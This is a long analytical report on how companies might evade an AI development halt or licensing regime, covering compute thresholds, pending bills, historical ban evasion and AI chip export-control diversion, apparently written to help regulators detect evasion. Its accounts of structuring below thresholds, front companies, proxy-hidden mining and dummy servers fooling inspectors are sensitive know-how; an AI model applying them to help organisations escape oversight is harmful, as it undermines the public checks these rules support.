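# How organisations could evade an AI development halt or licensing regime, and how regulators could detect it

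## AI halts and licences, and what evading them means

An AI halt is a legally binding stop on some or all advanced AI development. A licensing regime allows a covered AI activity only with prior official permission. Rules of either kind usually take time to make, and the companies concerned follow the process as legislators debate bills and agencies draft the details. The notice period is the time between the first credible sign of a rule and the day a government can enforce it. Some organisations will use it to prepare to comply. Others may pre-position themselves, which means arranging their ownership, hardware, staff or location so that they can continue the covered activity despite the rule.

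### Why the rules count computation

Developers make an AI model by training it, which means running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one of these calculations, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, with a capital S, which is the number of operations a chip or cluster of chips can perform each second.

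A compute threshold is the amount of computation or hardware above which a rule applies. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations (FLOP) a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, while sixteen would need about fifty years.

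The case for counting computation is mostly practical. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that regulators can measure it, that nobody can train a leading model without it, and that a limit on it takes effect before a dangerous system exists. The main alternative they consider, testing models for dangerous abilities, misses failures that nobody thought to test for. The hardware also makes computation easier to count, since AI chips are expensive and specialised and leading developers need thousands of them, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

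A fixed limit on computation becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation each year. A limit that looks strict when legislators draft it may be loose by the time it takes effect. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the limits regularly, and they cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. However, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, observe that as the computation needed for a violation falls, more organisations become able to commit one and enforcement gets harder. A long notice period therefore gives organisations time to prepare, and it may also increase the number that could benefit from preparing.

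### The law as it stands

The main AI laws in Europe and the American states impose duties on developers of large models. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise, and the provider must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties. None of the four laws halts development or requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

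The United States has many federal bills but no comparable statute. The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the outlook somewhat. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but report that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. President Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI, remains in office. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a similar outlook, with more bills, some of them bipartisan, and real doubt about which can become law.

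### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The US government has made a company take AI models out of service once, through export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models. A US official confirmed to reporters that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter, as quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were. It threatened civil and criminal penalties.

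Export law treats giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice. Anthropic said the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards of Fable 5, and thought the response disproportionate. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models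 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

Unlike a development halt, this order only required licences for access to two finished models. Nothing in the reported text stopped Anthropic from training a successor, and its other models stayed on sale. The order had a small effect on development, because foreign employees could not work with the two models until the exemption took effect or the order was lifted. Its legal basis was also untested. According to Mondaq, Commerce had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology, and three of its advisory opinions had held that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Even if a court upheld it, a government that wanted to halt training would probably need a different statute. Export law depends on a transfer to someone foreign, and a company that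 trains a model in its home country, employing only that country's citizens, makes no such transfer.

The episode is also relevant because the order took effect with almost no notice. A rule that takes effect immediately leaves organisations no time to prepare to evade it, but also no time to prepare to comply, and Anthropic ended up cutting off every user of the two models, including the Americans the order did not concern.

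### Proposed halts

The idea of a general halt first reached a wide public in March 2023, when more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March, quotes the letter in its findings. It also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in 2026 that they would favour a pause or a slowdown if others joined. A company that pauses voluntarily sets the scope of the pause itself and evades no rule when it resumes, though it may break a promise.

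The moratorium bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day of enactment until Congress had passed laws on product approval, workers and the environment and had expressly ended the moratorium. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced the proposal with Sanders, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The bill mainly covers data centres that have a power capacity above 20 megawatts and the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the threshold is about 20,000 H100-equivalents. The bill also covers smaller sites that serve "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", but doesn't define "at scale". Existing data centres could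 still train models, which would make capacity built before enactment more valuable and give companies an incentive to build early, as they lawfully could.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. The summary published by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and review processes in place. After that, a licensing regime would require companies to get authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful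 AI in the US*, which describes the bill as still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass, though that was before the elections.

This bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, and the official summary gives no computation threshold. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts but cannot test the abilities of a system that does not exist yet. An organisation could therefore claim, honestly or not, that it did not expect its model to meet the definition. However, the penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, and they run to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the summary calls a "corporate death penalty" for companies. If the final text kept the wording on circumvention, some conduct that only avoids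 a definition under other proposals might be an offence under this one.

The strictest limits come from outside government. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, have drafted an international agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Some existing models were trained with more compute than the upper limit allows. The draft's examples are DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale danger begins and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

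The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. This is stricter than requiring owners to register the chips. At the rough speeds given earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which suggests that the limit has a wide margin. The draft separately restricts research on algorithms that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Counting chips is of little use to inspectors here, because much of this research needs only people and modest equipment. An organisation trying to evade this restriction would have to protect its staff and know-how first.

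Two other proposals rely less on a single numerical threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is usually known by its image of a "Pause Button". It combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and their buyers, and controls on exports and production. It mentions 10^25 FLOP, and 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster, as triggers that regulatory proposals often cite, not as its own limits. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, relies more on licensing. In a comparison of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten list it as including licences for developers or users, approval before training, and know-your-customer checks, which require a supplier to establish who its customer is and who is behind that customer. Of the eight proposals, only two include developer or user licences, and four require approval before training.

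### Licences and emergency powers

Representative Pramila Jayapal has also proposed a licensing regime, the National AI Charter Act. It would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to seek a charter from Congress, and smaller ones to seek one from a new federal authority, with reapproval every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that the framework has been published but not yet introduced as a bill. The article also notes that the framework neither defines "AI company" nor explains how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. Those are the gaps that would matter most to a pre-positioned organisation, because a company's value depends partly on where its owners draw its boundaries.

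A third group of proposals would let the government stop one developer or one model at a time. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted by Crowell & Moring). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a narrower draft that Anthropic has circulated. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt a model that poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

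An order under these emergency powers might come with only hours of warning, as the letter of June 2026 did. But the statute behind it would have been public for months or years, so a developer that expected an order could make general preparations to evade it without knowing its date.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938, uses the same 10^26 threshold as California. According to Congress Docket, a third-party bill tracker, it covers any "advanced" system above that level and sets fines of at least $1 million a day. The thresholds compare as follows.

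| Rule or proposal | Status | Threshold | Effect above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 FLOP | Duties on the provider |
| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 FLOP | Duties on the developer |
| S. 2938, as summarised by Congress Docket | Bill | 10^26 FLOP | Federal rules for "advanced" systems, with daily fines |
| Data-centre moratorium, U.S. Senate bill S. 4214 | Bill | 20 megawatts, with dense racks or liquid cooling | No building or upgrading |
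| MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues | Proposed treaty | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| | | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| | | 16 H100-equivalents | Monitored facilities only |

### Preparation, avoidance and concealed violation

Organisations that expect a halt or a licensing requirement can respond in three different ways, and an investigator who confuses these responses will either harass lawful businesses or miss offenders.

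Lawful preparation includes planning for compliance, applying early for a licence, selling a data centre, or moving a laboratory abroad openly, with the usual filings and announcements. Even an open move may defeat the purpose of a national halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is why they want a global agreement. Governments can respond to open relocation through diplomacy and by extending what the statute covers. Sanders's data-centre bill, for instance, would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

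Avoidance means doing what a rule was meant to stop while staying outside its wording. The standard form is structuring, which means splitting an activity into parts that each stay below a threshold. Every figure in the table creates some incentive to do this. Whether avoidance is lawful depends on how the rule is drafted. A rule that adds together the holdings of affiliates (companies that control one another or share a controller) rules out some avoidance, and a penalty for circumvention, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, may rule out more.

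The third response is concealed violation, in which the organisation does what the rule forbids, or lacks the licence it requires, and hides the fact. The central example in the research on treaties is undeclared compute, meaning AI hardware that should have been reported to the regulator and was not. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory onwards, the only hidden hardware left to find is what existed when the agreement began. The notice period is therefore particularly important, because buying chips before the agreement begins breaks no rule. The offence begins when the organisation fails to declare them, and an investigator has to prove that it still held the chips on the day the duty to declare applied.

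The same purchase or new subsidiary can thus belong to any of the three, and the corporate form seldom shows which. A shell company has no substantial business of its own. Many are lawful, and ordinary firms use them to hold property or prepare a sale. A front company has a visible business that hides the party or activity it serves. A nominee is a person or firm that holds shares or office on behalf of someone else, which is also lawful in many settings. The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the organisation. A shell with a nominee director becomes relevant to a regulator when it also holds AI hardware, or when its beneficial owner is a developer bound by the rule.

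As of early December 2026, no known court case, official investigation or press report documents an organisation preparing in advance to evade an AI halt. This is weak evidence that none has done so, since there has been no general halt to evade and successful cases would be the last to surface. Predictions therefore have to draw on related evidence: the smuggling of AI chips past export controls, companies' behaviour before other prohibitions, and modelling. Modelling needs careful interpretation because it can omit practical obstacles. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, assess only technical feasibility and leave aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions that would often determine whether real evasion succeeded.

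## What organisations did before and during other bans

There has not yet been a general AI halt, so the best historical evidence on evasion comes from organisations that faced other bans. Four cases are useful: German submarine design after the First World War, the Soviet biological weapons programme, Bitcoin mining in China, and the transfer of a Russian businessman's companies to his wife in 2022. The quality of the evidence varies a lot. The first two cases rest on general histories, the third on statistical estimates, and the fourth mainly on a court judgment after a full trial.

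### German submarines and a Dutch design office

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles required Germany to destroy its submarines or give them to other nations, and forbade it to build or buy new ones. The German navy risked losing its designers' skills as well as its boats.

On 21 July 1922, three years after the Treaty of Versailles, three German shipyards used money from the navy to found a Dutch company, NV Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). Hans Techel, a former director of submarine design at the Germaniawerft shipyard in Kiel, became technical director. The staff worked in Kiel until 1925, when IvS settled its legal position with the Dutch government. Eleven of them then moved to an office in The Hague, although much of the design work stayed in the German yards.

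IvS was a front company that sold submarine designs to foreign navies, and this trade hid its work for its most important customer, Germany. A Rotterdam yard built two submarines to IvS designs for Turkey, a yard in Cádiz built one for Spain, and a yard in Turku, Finland, built four between 1927 and 1933. Several of these became prototypes for later German classes. The contracts also let IvS employees, many of them former German naval personnel, train crews and take part in trials, so Germany learned how its designs performed at sea without owning a submarine.

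The sales were public, and Dutch newspapers wrote about the Turkish boats in 1927. The secret was who paid for the design office, IvS, and why. Some of this came out the same year, about five years after IvS was set up, when a Berlin newspaper exposed secret funds that a naval officer, Captain Walter Lohmann, had used for covert rearmament. The German defence minister lost his post over the scandal, but IvS kept working. In 1933 the navy opened a school for submarine crews under the name "Submarine Defence School", and in 1935 Germany began building submarines openly.

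### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It allows work on dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectorate.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but in April 1974, eleven months before the convention took effect, it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that became the core of the largest known biological weapons programme. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people in research institutes, pilot plants and factories that could serve either medicine or weapons. Soviet planners had been hiding weapons capacity inside new civilian plants since the 1950s. After the convention, the government also built a large laboratory at Obolensk, near Moscow, where activity peaked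 in the mid-1980s, about a decade after the ban took effect.

The Soviet Union was therefore using a civilian network, Biopreparat, as a front for a military programme, even though it was bound by the treaty. The first public sign of Soviet weapons work came in April 1979, when anthrax spores accidentally escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. The site was not part of Biopreparat, so even a government that disbelieved this explanation would not have learned of the civilian network from the accident.

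Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was from two of its scientists. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist, defected to Britain in 1989, fifteen years after Biopreparat was founded, and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

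### Bitcoin mining in China

China's June 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a natural comparison because mining, like AI training, takes a lot of hardware and electricity. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to the currency's shared ledger, and the winners earn new coins. The combined computing power of these machines is called the hashrate.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimate each country's share of the bitcoin hashrate, the total computing power used for mining. China had about half of it before it banned mining, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* reports that the share had already been falling for some time. Some miners may have left because they expected a ban, but the figures alone don't show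 why.

| Period | China's estimated share of the hashrate |
|---|---|
| Before the ban | About half |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| January 2022 | 21.11% |

By January 2022 the United States had 37.84 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining and Kazakhstan had 13.22 per cent, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence*. Much of the industry had evidently moved out of China, although country shares do not distinguish between machines that left China and new ones installed elsewhere.

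Cambridge's figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. Most miners work through pools, which combine many miners' computing power and divide the earnings. Cambridge gets its location data from pools that agree to share it, and a miner who connects through a proxy, a server that relays internet traffic, appears to be wherever the proxy is. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that Chinese miners apparently hid behind overseas proxies until they thought it safe to stop. According to The Block, the Cambridge team considered a complete shutdown followed by a sudden return unlikely "given physical constraints" and thought a flaw in its method more probable.

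China's 21 per cent share for January 2022 has the same weakness, because it would exclude miners who were still using proxies. The true share may therefore have been higher. The sample could also be unrepresentative, since it covers only the pools that cooperate.

These data contain no evidence of front companies or nominees. The miners who stayed seem to have relied on being hard to see, and Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* quotes Cambridge researchers who name off-grid electricity and scattered, small-scale sites as major means of avoiding the authorities. Public accounts say little about how the authorities searched or how many miners they caught, so the case is a poor guide to which detection methods work. The underground mining became public knowledge in May 2022, about eleven months after the ban, when Cambridge published the new estimates.

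### A transfer on the eve of sanctions

When the European Union lists a person under its Russia sanctions, banks and companies in the EU must freeze whatever that person owns or controls, and may not make money available to them. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and on 9 March the EU listed Andrey Melnichenko, the founder of the fertiliser producer EuroChem and the coal company SUEK. The fullest account of what happened to his companies is the London High Court's judgment in *LLC EuroChem North-West-2 v Société Générale S.A* (2025). EuroChem had sued two banks after they refused, because of the sanctions, to pay out on guarantees for a building project.

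Melnichenko had put the companies into a trust in 2006. A new version of the trust in 2015 made him its only beneficiary and provided that his wife Aleksandra would automatically replace him if he died or resigned. Wealthy families commonly plan for succession this way. The arrangement also let him change the beneficiary of two very large companies by signing one document when the war began, and he did so in a deed dated 8 March 2022, the day before his listing.

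It is disputed whether Melnichenko signed the deed on 8 March. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that he had feared sanctions since the start of the war and told the trustees that day that he was retiring as beneficiary (Cyprus Mail, *How a Russian billionaire shielded assets from European sanctions*, 2022). One said he gave the instructions from a retreat near Mount Kilimanjaro, where he was celebrating his fiftieth birthday. The judge, Mr Justice Bright, thought it more likely that someone created the deed on 9 or 10 March and backdated it. The earliest disclosed document mentioning the deed was an email of 10 March, and the attached file had the same date in its metadata. Melnichenko's letter resigning as a EuroChem director was dated 9 March, though he signed it on the 10th, and people working for him had backdated an indemnity for other family trusts to 28 February.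 Neither Melnichenko nor the witness to the deed gave evidence. Interfax's *Andrei Melnichenko exits SUEK board, ceases to be company's beneficiary*, from 10 March, says that he stopped being SUEK's beneficiary following his sanctions listing, which is consistent with the judge's view but too loosely worded to settle the date.

The judge also found that Aleksandra Melnichenko was her husband's proxy. Andrei Fokin, who had managed Melnichenko's family office, was the trust's new protector, and the trustee needed his consent for some decisions. In April 2023, after the EU had sanctioned her too, she wrote to the trustee's chairman asking to restore the position as of 7 March 2022. The only credible explanation the judge could see for the letter was that the transfer had been a manoeuvre to evade sanctions and was no longer useful.

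Within days of the listing, EuroChem managers circulated a memo proposing to divide the group into a Russian part, a Swiss-based international part and a trading part in a country without sanctions. The group largely did this over the following year. Its trading business moved to Dubai, as did the Melnichenkos. Executives in Switzerland and the EU signed undertakings to keep Andrey Melnichenko out of the business, and an outside auditor checked that they complied. The judge accepted that these measures had probably worked for the European companies from about 2023. The measures did not cover the companies in Russia or the United Arab Emirates.

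Melnichenko gives a different account. He told Ronald Noble, a former head of Interpol who became a director of the trustee, that he had parted with the assets in 2006 and reduced his involvement over the years until he resigned. He has called the sanctions "unjust" and says he has no political affiliations, according to Claims Journal's *Sanctioned Billionaire-Linked Firm Loses $243M UK Bond Suit* (2025). The couple's representative called his wife's listing "irrational" because she had never been a Russian citizen or lived in Russia (Gauthier-Villars (2022)). According to Interfax's *SUEK commits to withholding payments in favor of Melnichenko, Rashevsky*, SUEK's financial reports state that she neither owns the trust's assets nor influences its management. This may well be true, but it doesn't establish who does influence the management.

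Melnichenko's resignation became public almost at once, but his successor's name emerged only about two months later, when the Swiss newspaper Tages-Anzeiger reported it in May 2022, as Swissinfo recounts. By then Swiss officials had spent several weeks reviewing the two companies and had let them operate normally, on the grounds that Melnichenko was no longer involved. The European Commission said it had no information about the transfer. The EU listed Aleksandra Melnichenko on 3 June, describing her as "associated with a leading businessperson" (Brown (2022), in *European Commission adds EuroChem's Aleksandra Melnichenko to sanctions list*). In July 2025, more than three years after the deed, the court found that she was a proxy.

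Even that finding may not be final, because EuroChem won permission to appeal (Beaver, 2025, *EuroChem Can Appeal €212M Bond Ruling Over EU Sanctions*). In September 2026 a London judge lifted an injunction that had protected the payments, because sanctions rulings had effectively blocked them (Beaver, 2026, *EuroChem Loses Injunction As Sanctions Halt €212M Payouts*). European Interest's *Top EU Court carves out EuroChem from Russia sanctions web* reports that an order by the president of the EU's Court of Justice states that the trust's assets are not frozen. If the report is accurate, judges in London and Luxembourg have taken opposite views of the same trust. Because authorities apply tests of ownership and control differently, a well-documented case can remain contested for years.

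### How far the cases resemble an AI halt

The four cases are good evidence that organisations evade bans, but much weaker evidence that they use the notice period to prepare. Only Biopreparat clearly began between a rule's announcement and its entry into force. IvS was set up three years after the treaty. Some Chinese miners may have left early, but nobody has shown that they were anticipating the ban. The London judge thought the deed was probably made after the listing it was supposed to precede.

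They do suggest how long different preparations take. Melnichenko could change the beneficiary of his companies in a day because the trust already existed. Reorganising the group took about a year, and IvS needed three years to open its Dutch office. An AI company given a few hours' warning of an order could perhaps still change its owners on paper, but it could hardly build a data centre or move a research team abroad. A long notice period would therefore matter most for hardware and staff. The EuroChem case also suggests that investigators should look for arrangements much older than the rule and not take the date on a document as proof of when someone signed it.

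Specialist staff are the closest parallel between IvS and AI. Through IvS, Germany kept a small group of designers employed on lawful foreign work, so their skills were available when it wanted submarines again. An AI developer could similarly keep its researchers together on permitted projects, perhaps in another country. Regulators would find this hard to police because the projects might be entirely genuine. But specialists know what they are working on, and Biopreparat's secrecy failed when two of its specialists left. A private AI company in an open society would probably find it harder to keep such a secret for fifteen years, because its staff could emigrate or talk to foreign journalists more easily than Soviet citizens could.

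Large AI clusters are also bulky, as Bitcoin mines were, but finding one would reveal less about its use. An article in War on the Rocks comparing the monitoring of AI computing with earlier arms control places these clusters between two cases contrasted by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas in biotechnology the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. AI clusters are visible because they need power, cooling and thousands of chips, but the same cluster can run permitted research, commercial products or a forbidden training run. An inspector who found one would still need to establish what it had been computing, which was unnecessary with secret Bitcoin mines because their machines do little else.

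AI hardware may also be harder to scatter. Mining machines can work almost independently, whereas the chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, which favours big sites with fast connections. Methods for training across distant sites exist and could reduce the advantage of big sites. The Chinese case still shows the risk of relying on one indicator, since a data series that seemed to measure the whole industry showed no mining in China for two months.

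A larger difference is that Germany and the Soviet Union were states evading treaties that bound them, so they could use public money and official secrecy. A company evading its own government's halt would have neither, and that government could search its premises and question its bankers. The older cases are more relevant to an international agreement, because a government might protect a domestic developer or run a secret project itself.

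The product is also different. Each submarine needed a shipyard, steel and a trained crew, so other countries still had time to respond after they discovered the designs. Mining earns money only while the machines are running, so investigators have a continuing activity to find. A trained AI model is a set of files, so once a forbidden training run has finished, the owner can copy the model to other places and disperse the hardware. Discovery after five years, as with IvS, would come too late to prevent the training, though it might still support a prosecution.

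### Why the known cases mislead

All four cases are known because someone eventually exposed them, so they are a biased sample that leaves out any evasion nobody discovered. A historian listing violations of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1988 would have omitted Biopreparat, although it was then fourteen years old and employed tens of thousands of people.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 100 organisations begin evading a rule on the same day. Fifty are careless and evade it for two years on average before someone finds them, and fifty are careful and evade it for twenty. If each organisation's risk of discovery stays constant over time, investigators will know of about 57 cases after five years, 46 careless and 11 careful. These known cases will have lasted about 1.7 years on average, compared with eleven years for all 100. A regulator who looked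 only at the known cases would conclude that evaders are mostly careless and that detection is fast.

The bias also affects what the cases appear to show about detection methods. Defectors exposed Biopreparat, but programmes from which nobody defected may still be unknown, so the case cannot show how often insiders come forward. The detailed evidence about EuroChem became public largely because the company sued for about €212 million, and the court could then order it to disclose documents. An owner who made the same transfer but never sued would have left outsiders much less evidence to examine.

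However, someone who reads only about evasion may well overestimate how common it is. Organisations that considered evading a ban and decided to comply rarely leave a record, and historians have little reason to write about them. The cases therefore cannot show what proportion of organisations would try to evade an AI halt.

The mining estimates suffer less from this problem because they are meant to cover the whole industry, including miners the authorities never caught. China's share in January 2022 was roughly two-fifths of its share before the ban. The worldwide hashrate had recovered by then, so very roughly two-fifths of the original computing power may have been running in China in defiance of the ban. This is the closest any of the four cases comes to a rate of non-compliance. However, it measures computing power rather than the number of organisations involved, and it depends on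 the same location data that showed zero a few months earlier. Prosecutions for smuggling AI chips concern the right hardware, but they cover only detected cases, so they have the same selection bias as the histories.

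## What AI chip export controls have shown

The closest evidence on how organisations might evade an AI halt comes from American controls on the export of AI chips. These restrict who may receive the chips but not who may develop AI, so a Chinese laboratory can train a very large model on lawfully bought chips without violating the controls. But the controls cover the same chips as a compute threshold would, and four years of enforcement have produced court documents, trade data and several attempts to estimate how much evasion went undetected.

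The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. An exporter generally needs a licence from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send China a covered chip or a server that contains one. Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, chiefly the H100, the H200 and the newer B200. In April 2025 the department extended the controls to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but it lifted that restriction in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200 (The Wire China, 2026).

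### Buying before a control takes effect

Chip purchases are better evidence about the notice period than the historical cases. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. Nvidia was to deliver about $1 billion of these in 2023 and the rest in 2024. The rules of October 2023 then covered the A800, the main chip in the order, before most of the deliveries were due. The companies had enough warning to order the chips but not to receive most of them.

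The H20 was on sale for longer. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and its restriction in April 2025. That is about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or eleven times the capacity at which Sanders's data-centre bill would begin to apply. The purchases were lawful, and Epoch AI does not call them stockpiling. The H20 was among the best chips Chinese companies could legally buy, so they had reason to buy it whether or not they expected a ban. The total therefore doesn't show how many H20s they bought early because they expected one. To estimate that, an investigator would need monthly orders and some idea of what the buyers would have ordered anyway.

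Whatever the motive, the chips were already in China when the restriction took effect. Buying early required no front company or false documents, so it is probably also the most likely way to prepare for a halt. Export controls only stop new deliveries, however, and buying early would be less useful against a halt that also restricted the use of existing hardware.

The figures also help to explain why anyone smuggled chips while a legal alternative was on sale. At $18 billion for 220,000 H100-equivalents, H20 buyers paid about $80,000 for each unit of computing capacity. The servers in the largest smuggling case cost about $18,000 per unit from the manufacturer. Epoch AI puts resale prices at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, so even a smuggled server would have cost less than half as much per unit. (This measure counts only arithmetic speed. The H20 is relatively better at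 running finished models than at training new ones.)

### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer of AI servers: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The allegations below come mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

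The intermediary was a company in Southeast Asia that the indictment calls Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed its executives to order servers as though for the company's own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm then repackaged servers and sent them on to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly reached China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, but assumes between half and all of them went to China.

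Super Micro's own compliance process was the first check to fail. It relied on documents naming Company-1 as the end user, which prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives falsified. If so, a senior vice president at Super Micro was helping the buyer deceive Super Micro's compliance staff. A know-your-customer check depends on the supplier wanting to know who the customer is, but here some of the people who would profit from the sale allegedly hid that from their colleagues.

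Physical inspection was the second check. The defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. Super Micro's auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same dummies were allegedly ready for a Commerce Department inspection, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December. Sun is also accused of making false statements to an officer at that inspection. An inspector who counted boxes and read labels would have found roughly what the paperwork described. Checking the location of the chips themselves might have worked better, because a replica has no working chip to respond.

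Surveillance footage of Sun and a broker preparing the dummies is strong evidence for a trial, but the U.S. Department of Justice does not say what first made investigators suspicious. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public. It also quotes prosecutors as saying that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying. This may be the most useful detail for a regulator, because an official can ask about a buyer's building, electricity supply and cooling before approving a sale, without having to catch anyone diverting servers.

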